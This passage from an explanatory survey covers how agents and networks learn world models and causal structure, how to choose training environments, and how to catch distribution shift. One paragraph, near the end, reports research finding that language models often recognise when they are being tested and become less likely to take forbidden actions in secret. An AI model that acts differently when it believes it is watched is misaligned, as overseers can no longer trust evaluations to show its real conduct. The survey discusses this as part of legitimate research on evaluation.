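Developers often find it easier to give an agent new goals in one world than to build new worlds. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must learn to achieve many goals in a world whose rules never change. The agent sees the whole state of the world and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, and some goals let it choose between sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

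From such an agent's choices, an outsider can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The outsider offers the agent two incompatible ways to reach a goal and watches which one it picks. For example, the agent may have to try a sticky door 50 times, betting at the start on whether it will open at most k times or more than k times. If the door opens 30% of the time, a good agent changes its bet when k is near 15. The error in the outsider's estimate is at most

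√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = ½ and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.01 when n is 5,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could on sequences of 5,001 sub-goals must reveal P to within about 0.03. But the agent need not know the probabilities of rare events accurately. If P is 0.001, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.007, which is seven times P.

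Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. Suppose one action opens a door 90% of the time and another 80%. An agent with a single try needs to know only which action is better, and it would make the same choice if the chances were 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind don't usefully narrow down the probabilities.

They tested the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data managed longer sequences, and their choices gave more accurate estimates. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's condition, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This result is encouraging for real agents, which are unlikely to be reliable at every goal, but the test world was tiny.

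Coping with new goals requires less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. An agent can plan for any goal if it knows the probability of each combination of X and Y after each action. Those probabilities are almost always compatible with both X → Y and Y → X, so the agent can plan without knowing which is correct. It would need to know the direction to predict what happens to Y when someone intervenes on X. Adding goals in a fixed world can therefore teach an agent to predict that world very well without teaching it some of the causal facts it would need in new environments.

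### Networks trained on many causal systems

The theorems describe what a competent agent must know, but whether varied training gives networks that knowledge is an empirical question. Some of the clearest positive results come from training on many causal systems.

In 2019, Dasgupta and others trained a network with a memory on systems of five variables. The arrows between the variables had weights of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible systems. In each episode, the network had a few steps to investigate a new system. The experimenters then set one variable to a low value, and the network had to pick the variable that would now be highest. The reward depended only on this answer. The network learned to choose informative interventions while investigating, and it could answer questions about systems that were not in its training data.

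The causal links differed between episodes, so the network could not have earned the reward by relying on a fixed set of correlations. It had to learn a way of finding causes. But all the systems were small and linear, and the final question was always about an intervention. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce causal inference when the tasks require it, but not that varied training does so in general.

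Researchers have since applied this idea to tables of data. In 2025, Robertson and others trained a transformer called Do-PFN on many artificial causal systems. It received ordinary records from each system and had to predict what would happen if someone set one of the variables. On new artificial systems, it estimated causal effects accurately without the causal graph.

Such a model cannot recover information that the records do not contain. In the earlier pair of Gaussian systems with identical data, setting X to 3 gave Y an average of 3 in one and 0 in the other. If both were equally common in training, the model's best estimate would be 1.5, which is wrong for both. In cases like this, the model's answer depends on which systems the designers chose to generate. Applying such a model to a hospital's records therefore means assuming that the hospital resembles those systems.

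### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A network trained on many systems can also make excellent predictions without having a causal model that it can use elsewhere. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and others trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million sequences from simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small amount of data to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for a simple formula that fitted its answers.

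The formula they found contained nested sine functions that made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas. When they applied the same search to predictions based on the true masses and positions, it found the correct formula, Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance.

Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study by Li and others, in which a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike those in training. But when Vafa and others later trained similar networks further to reconstruct the board from the moves, the reconstructed boards were often wrong, though they still allowed the right set of legal next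 moves. The networks had kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting legal moves and lost some of the others.

Liu and others replied to the orbit study in 2026 by having the network predict coordinates as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list of symbols, and by adding noise to the past positions during training. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. When they also limited it to the last few positions, it could no longer fit a whole ellipse, and its internal state came to represent forces. They attribute the original failure to the network's design rather than to a limit on transformers in general.

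The orbit study does not contradict the theorems, since its network never had to handle a change in the causes of motion. The simulated systems had different planets and starting positions, but the law of gravitation was the same in all of them, and nothing altered a star or planet partway through a sequence. A network that had learned to continue ellipses could do very well on such data. If the star's mass suddenly doubled while a planet was on a circular orbit, the planet would swing in to a third of its former distance, and a network that continued the old circle would be badly wrong. If the network were given the change as input and predicted the new orbit correctly, across many such changes, that would be much stronger evidence that it had learned how mass affects motion.

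The studies also use different tests of what a network has learned. Three predicted positions, close together in time, are enough to calculate a planet's acceleration. If the predictions are accurate enough, an outsider could therefore work out the law of gravitation from the network's outputs, much as the outsider in the kitchen worked out how often people fry. Vafa and others tested whether the network itself would use that law when learning a new task and found that it did not.

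## How should one choose what to vary?

The researchers kept the law of gravitation the same in all the simulated solar systems. Anyone who builds a set of training environments has to choose what to vary and what to keep fixed. Statisticians treat this choice as a problem of experimental design, in which an experimenter who can run only a limited number of experiments must decide which conditions to change and in what combinations.

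### Changing variables in groups

Suppose an analyst can randomize any of eight measured variables and wants to know which directly affect which. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, show that in the worst case this takes seven experiments if the analyst changes one variable at a time, but only four if the analyst changes them in groups.

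One can choose the groups by numbering the variables from 0 to 7 in binary, from 000 to 111. Each experiment randomises the variables with a 1 in a particular position.

| Experiment | Randomised | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Second digit | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 4, 5 |
| Third digit | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |

Any two variables' binary numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and leaves the other alone. Three digits are enough for eight variables because log₂(8) = 3.

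Variables 4 (100) and 5 (101) differ only in the third digit, so the third experiment randomises 5 but not 4, which cuts 5 off from its causes. If 5 directly affects 4, the two remain dependent in this experiment, whichever other variables the analyst takes into account. If some choice of those variables makes 4 and 5 independent, either 4 directly affects 5 or there is no direct link. The second experiment distinguishes these two cases because it randomises neither variable and so shows whether a direct link exists.

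All three experiments randomise variable 7 (111), so they show its effects but not its causes. The fourth experiment therefore records all eight variables without changing any of them.

An experiment separates two variables if it randomises one but not the other. Eight variables form 28 pairs, of which randomising one variable separates only seven and randomising four separates 16. Randomising several variables at once therefore reduces the number of experiments needed to separate every pair. For 1,000 variables, ten experiments are enough, compared with 999 when randomising one variable at a time. If the analyst can randomise at most two of eight variables at once, five experiments are enough.

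These numbers apply when data is unlimited and there are no loops or hidden common causes. Latent variables require more environments. The linear theorem of Lee and colleagues requires that, for any two variables, one environment changes the first but not the second and another does the reverse. The three-digit code fails this test because it never changes variable 0. With eight latent variables, passing it takes five environments.

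The binary code treats every pair of variables as equally worth separating. Someone training a robot instead wants to use a limited number of demonstrations on the changes that improve the robot most.

### Which factor repays more data?

In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) estimate this from data the developer already has. They list eight factors: table texture, lighting, camera position, distracting objects, background, table height, object position and the robot's starting position. Each demonstration varies one of them.

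To measure the value of a factor, they remove its demonstrations from the training data, then add them back in steps and train a new network at each step. They test every network in conditions like those where the robot will work and fit the curve

success rate = 1 − a(n + m)ᵇ

where n is the number of demonstrations that vary the factor, m is the number of other demonstrations, and b is negative. Extending the curve predicts how much K more demonstrations would help. Suppose the robot succeeds 50% of the time overall, and the curves predict 60% after 20 more demonstrations with varied lighting but 52% after 20 with varied camera positions. The method then recommends lighting, even if the robot currently does worse when the camera moves.

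In practice, Zha and colleagues usually group the factors in pairs and use the whole budget on the best pair. The table gives average success rates, in per cent, over five simulated tasks.

| How the new demonstrations were divided | 20 new | 100 new |
|---|---|---|
| By the scaling curves | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Equally among the factors | 48.1 | 55.4 |
| All on the factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8 | 58.5 |

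They did not test a random choice of factors, so the equal split is the closest comparison. The budget also counts only new demonstrations. It leaves out the twelve extra networks that the curves require with five factors, and the testing each network needs.

On real robots, the method raised success rates by up to 26% over the alternatives and came first in every task. But each network was tested in only about 15 trials. If a network's true success rate were 50%, chance would typically move its measured rate by about 13 percentage points, so the size of any single gain is uncertain.

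Concentrating on one pair of factors can also be a mistake. In a simulated pick-and-place task where the factors mattered about equally, dividing 20 demonstrations among all of them in proportion to predicted benefit gave 67.5% success, compared with 62.0% for the best pair alone.

### Letting the agent's results choose the levels

A simulator can produce new levels throughout training, so a program can keep adjusting the levels as the agent improves. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues call this *unsupervised environment design* in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). The developer supplies a world with free parameters, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and a program chooses their values.

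Random values rarely produce a real maze. A program that instead tries to minimise the agent's score soon learns to put the goal where nobody can reach it. Dennis and colleagues therefore choose levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. They estimate it by training a second agent on the same levels:

estimated regret = second agent's best score − first agent's average score

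Both agents score zero on an impossible maze, so its estimated regret is zero. The program is rewarded only for building mazes that the second agent can solve and the first cannot yet. As the first agent improves, the mazes have to become harder. Dennis and colleagues report that agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random or worst-case levels.

Later methods estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of its score. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that these estimates can be poor. The researchers checked two common estimates on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation game. The estimates did not reliably identify levels that the agent solved only some of the time, so much of its practice was on levels it had already mastered. In a version with several robots, the leading methods did no better than training on random levels.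 True regret worked well where the researchers could calculate it, so the problem was with the estimates.

Their alternative uses the fraction p of attempts in which the agent solves a level. They score each level by its *learnability*,

p(1 − p)

which is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. By default, they try the agent on 5,000 random levels and keep the 1,000 with the highest scores. For the next 50 training updates, half the levels come from this set and half are random. Then they test the agent again and choose a new set.

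This method did better than random levels and earlier methods in all four domains tested. To keep computation roughly equal, it received fewer updates in two domains, matching the computing time of a leading earlier method, and the same number of updates in the other two. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) has since adopted the learnability score. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) proposes a new estimate of regret and reports substantial gains over older estimates.

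Learnability scores can also be misleading. If a door opens at random half the time, its level gets the highest possible score even though there is nothing to learn. An agent that always runs past a misplaced coin has p = 0 on that level, so the level scores zero even though the true regret is as high as it can be. The random half of the training levels provides some protection, but only if the generator sometimes moves the coin.

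*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) alters existing worlds for language-model agents in response to an agent's failures. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the system might hide the mug in a drawer, shorten the description of the room, or add another task. It keeps a change only if new attempts show that the altered task is solvable and still challenging. The original program still checks for success. Agents that learned from the altered worlds scored up to 9.0 percentage points higher on new tasks than agents that learned from the original worlds. That comparison does not show how much of the gain came from targeting failures, since random alterations would also have added variety.

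### Choosing worlds by ability

Zhu and colleagues found that some of their 200 picture-based worlds interfered with each other in training, so they looked for a small set that would teach many abilities with little conflict. They collected 40 attempts in each world, half from the model they wanted to train and half from a stronger one. GPT-5 divided each attempt into steps, such as locating a target, and merged steps that required the same ability. This gave an ability profile for each world and a list of 72 core abilities.

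The selection starts with no worlds and repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

λ₁ × new abilities − λ₂ × redundancy − λ₃ × conflict

Redundancy is the similarity between the new world's profile and the closest profile already in the set. Conflict measures how strongly the new world's gradient opposes that of any world in the set. The λs weight each term. The process stopped after 30 worlds, when the set covered every core ability.

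The table gives success rates for one-step tasks and scaled scores for tasks with several steps, all in worlds the models had not trained on. The "4B" and "8B" models have 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training worlds | 4B, one step | 4B, several steps | 8B, one step | 8B, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| All available | 17.6 | 8.3 | 19.6 | 12.5 |
| 30 at random, spread over categories | 17.9 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 9.5 |
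| 30 chosen by ability | 21.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 17.0 |

With equal training, models trained on the chosen worlds scored 2 to 8 points higher than those trained on random ones. The term for avoiding conflict mattered most on multi-step tasks, where removing it lowered the 4B model's score to 6.8, below the untrained model's.

The training budget does not include the selection step, which took 8,000 attempts and many gradient calculations. Zhu and colleagues also built profiles for all 200 worlds, apparently including the 30 they used for testing. If so, the list of abilities to cover reflected what the test would require. A stricter comparison would use a list built from the training worlds alone.

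### When nobody recorded the environments

These methods all assume that the developer knows which environment each record came from. Many datasets lack these labels, so several other methods try to infer them from a model's mistakes. EIIL, which Creager and others published in 2021, first trains an ordinary model. It then splits the examples into groups so that the relationship between the model's predictions and the target differs as much as possible from group to group, and applies a method such as IRM to the groups. If the ordinary model relies on a spurious feature, one group will tend to contain the examples where that feature misleads it.

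XRM, which Pezeshki and others introduced in 2023, trains two networks on separate halves of the data. Each network learns the other's confident mistakes as if they were correct, which strengthens any reliance on spurious features. XRM then forms the groups using each network's mistakes on the half it did not train on.

Both methods depend on the model making the right kind of mistake. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that inputs and targets alone cannot in general show which features are invariant. Their example uses two systems in which a digit's shape and colour each match a yes-or-no label most of the time.

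In system A, the shape is generated first, and the label matches it with probability 0.75 in both environments. The colour depends on the label and matches it with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. In system B, the colour is generated first, and the label matches it with probability 0.85 in both environments. The shape depends on the label and matches it with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. The invariant feature is therefore shape in A and colour in B.

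The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| | Both match | Only shape | Only colour | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, environment 1 | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| A, environment 2 | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| A, pooled equally | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| B, environment 1 | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
| B, environment 2 | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
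| B, pooled equally | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

The pooled rows are identical, so no method that uses only pooled data can tell the systems apart. The difference is easy to see when each row is marked with its environment. In A, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while in B it matches 80% in one and 70% in the other.

Lin and colleagues built a set of coloured digits for each system and tested the trained models in an environment where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

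| Method | Environment labels | A: shape is invariant | B: colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

An ordinary network relies mainly on colour in both cases, because colour is the better predictor in the pooled data. EIIL therefore discards colour, which is correct for A and wrong for B. Its success on the usual coloured digits depends on the assumption that the strongest feature is spurious.

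Lin and colleagues replace labels with extra information, such as the time or place of each record, and use it to find the division of the data that most exposes unstable features. This works only if the relation between the invariant features and the target stays the same in every division, and if every spurious feature's relation to the target changes in at least one. The extra information also can't be a direct cause or effect of the target.

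In one experiment, models learned to predict the prices of houses built before 1950 and were tested on newer ones. Dividing the data by year of construction gave an average squared error of 0.33, compared with 0.48 for pooled training and 0.96 for EIIL. In another, models learned to identify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and were tested on data from Africa. Pooled training was 58.3% accurate, EIIL 64.8%, and the new method 66.1% when it used location. Guessing the groups can therefore work well in practice, but a developer can't tell whether it has without labelled data from the new setting.

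### Factors nobody can vary

*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) describes a circular problem in which one must already know which correlations are spurious to choose the environments that would reveal them. The paper's system learns which alterations of the training data to use as environments. But it chooses from a family that people have defined, such as rotating a picture or changing how strongly colour correlates with the label, and designers would include colour only if they already suspected that it mattered.

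The other methods have the same limit. Scaling curves rank only the factors on the developer's list, and a program that designs levels can set only the parameters the developer left free. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that listing every relevant edge case may be impossible. CoinRun's designers could easily have moved the coin, and GPT-4's developers could have included more languages in its safety training, but only if they had thought to do so.

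Some changes are also impossible to produce in advance. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used alarm for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the alarm was sounding without good reason (Finlayson and others, 2021). Training on records from more hospitals would not have prevented this, since no record from before the pandemic included patients with COVID-19.

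A language model's belief that it is being tested is especially hard to vary, because developers would have to mislead the model without it noticing. In 2025, Schoen and others reported that models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. They also found evidence that this belief made the models less likely to take forbidden actions in secret. Developers can make tests more realistic and can study records of real use afterwards. But if a model always recognises a test, the belief is constant across the test results, just as W was constant across the training records. Developers then cannot learn from the results what the model does without that belief.

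### Catching what training missed

A *stress test* is a search for conditions in which a system fails. An agent that always solves 95% of levels and never solves the rest has an average of 95%, but a score of zero on its worst 5%. Rutherford and colleagues measure performance on the worst levels by running an agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels. Because some levels look bad only by chance, they then rerun the agent on the levels where it did worst and report the new success rate. The test levels still come from the generator, so this method will not reveal a problem with a coin that the generator never moves.

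Developers can get some idea of how a system copes with unforeseen changes by holding a known factor constant in training and then varying it in testing. The first point on each of Zha and colleagues' curves comes from such a test, in which a network trained without variation in a factor or pair of factors and then worked in conditions where it varied. If success drops sharply for several known factors, an unknown one may well cause a similar drop.

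*Monitoring* means comparing the data a system receives in use with its training data. Whether it detects a change depends on what the system records. In the earlier example Y ← X₁ + 2W + U, suppose W falls from 1 to 0 and nobody records it. The distribution of X₁ stays the same, so monitoring X₁ alone misses the change, even though predictions become 2 too high on average. If the system also records the effect X₂, with g = 1, its average falls from 2 to 0 and reveals the change. Otherwise, the developer has to wait for the true values of Y, which in a hospital may take months.

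A system can also *abstain*, which means giving no answer when an input looks too unfamiliar. Beede and others (2020) described how Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease did this in clinics in Thailand, where nurses often had to take photographs in poor light. The system rejected photographs below a certain quality, including 21% of 1,838 images in the first six months. This avoided some unreliable diagnoses, but patients whose photographs were rejected might have to travel to another clinic.

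Developers can also train several copies of a model and have the system abstain when the copies disagree. This catches some of the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies on unfamiliar pictures. It misses errors that all the copies share, which accounted for most of the drop in accuracy in their tests.

The robot system of Nie and colleagues checks whether an action had its intended effect, rather than relying only on how familiar the scene looks. If the action failed, the robot can look again, change its plan or ask a person for another demonstration. This check can catch a failure that no camera image would have predicted, but only after the robot has acted.
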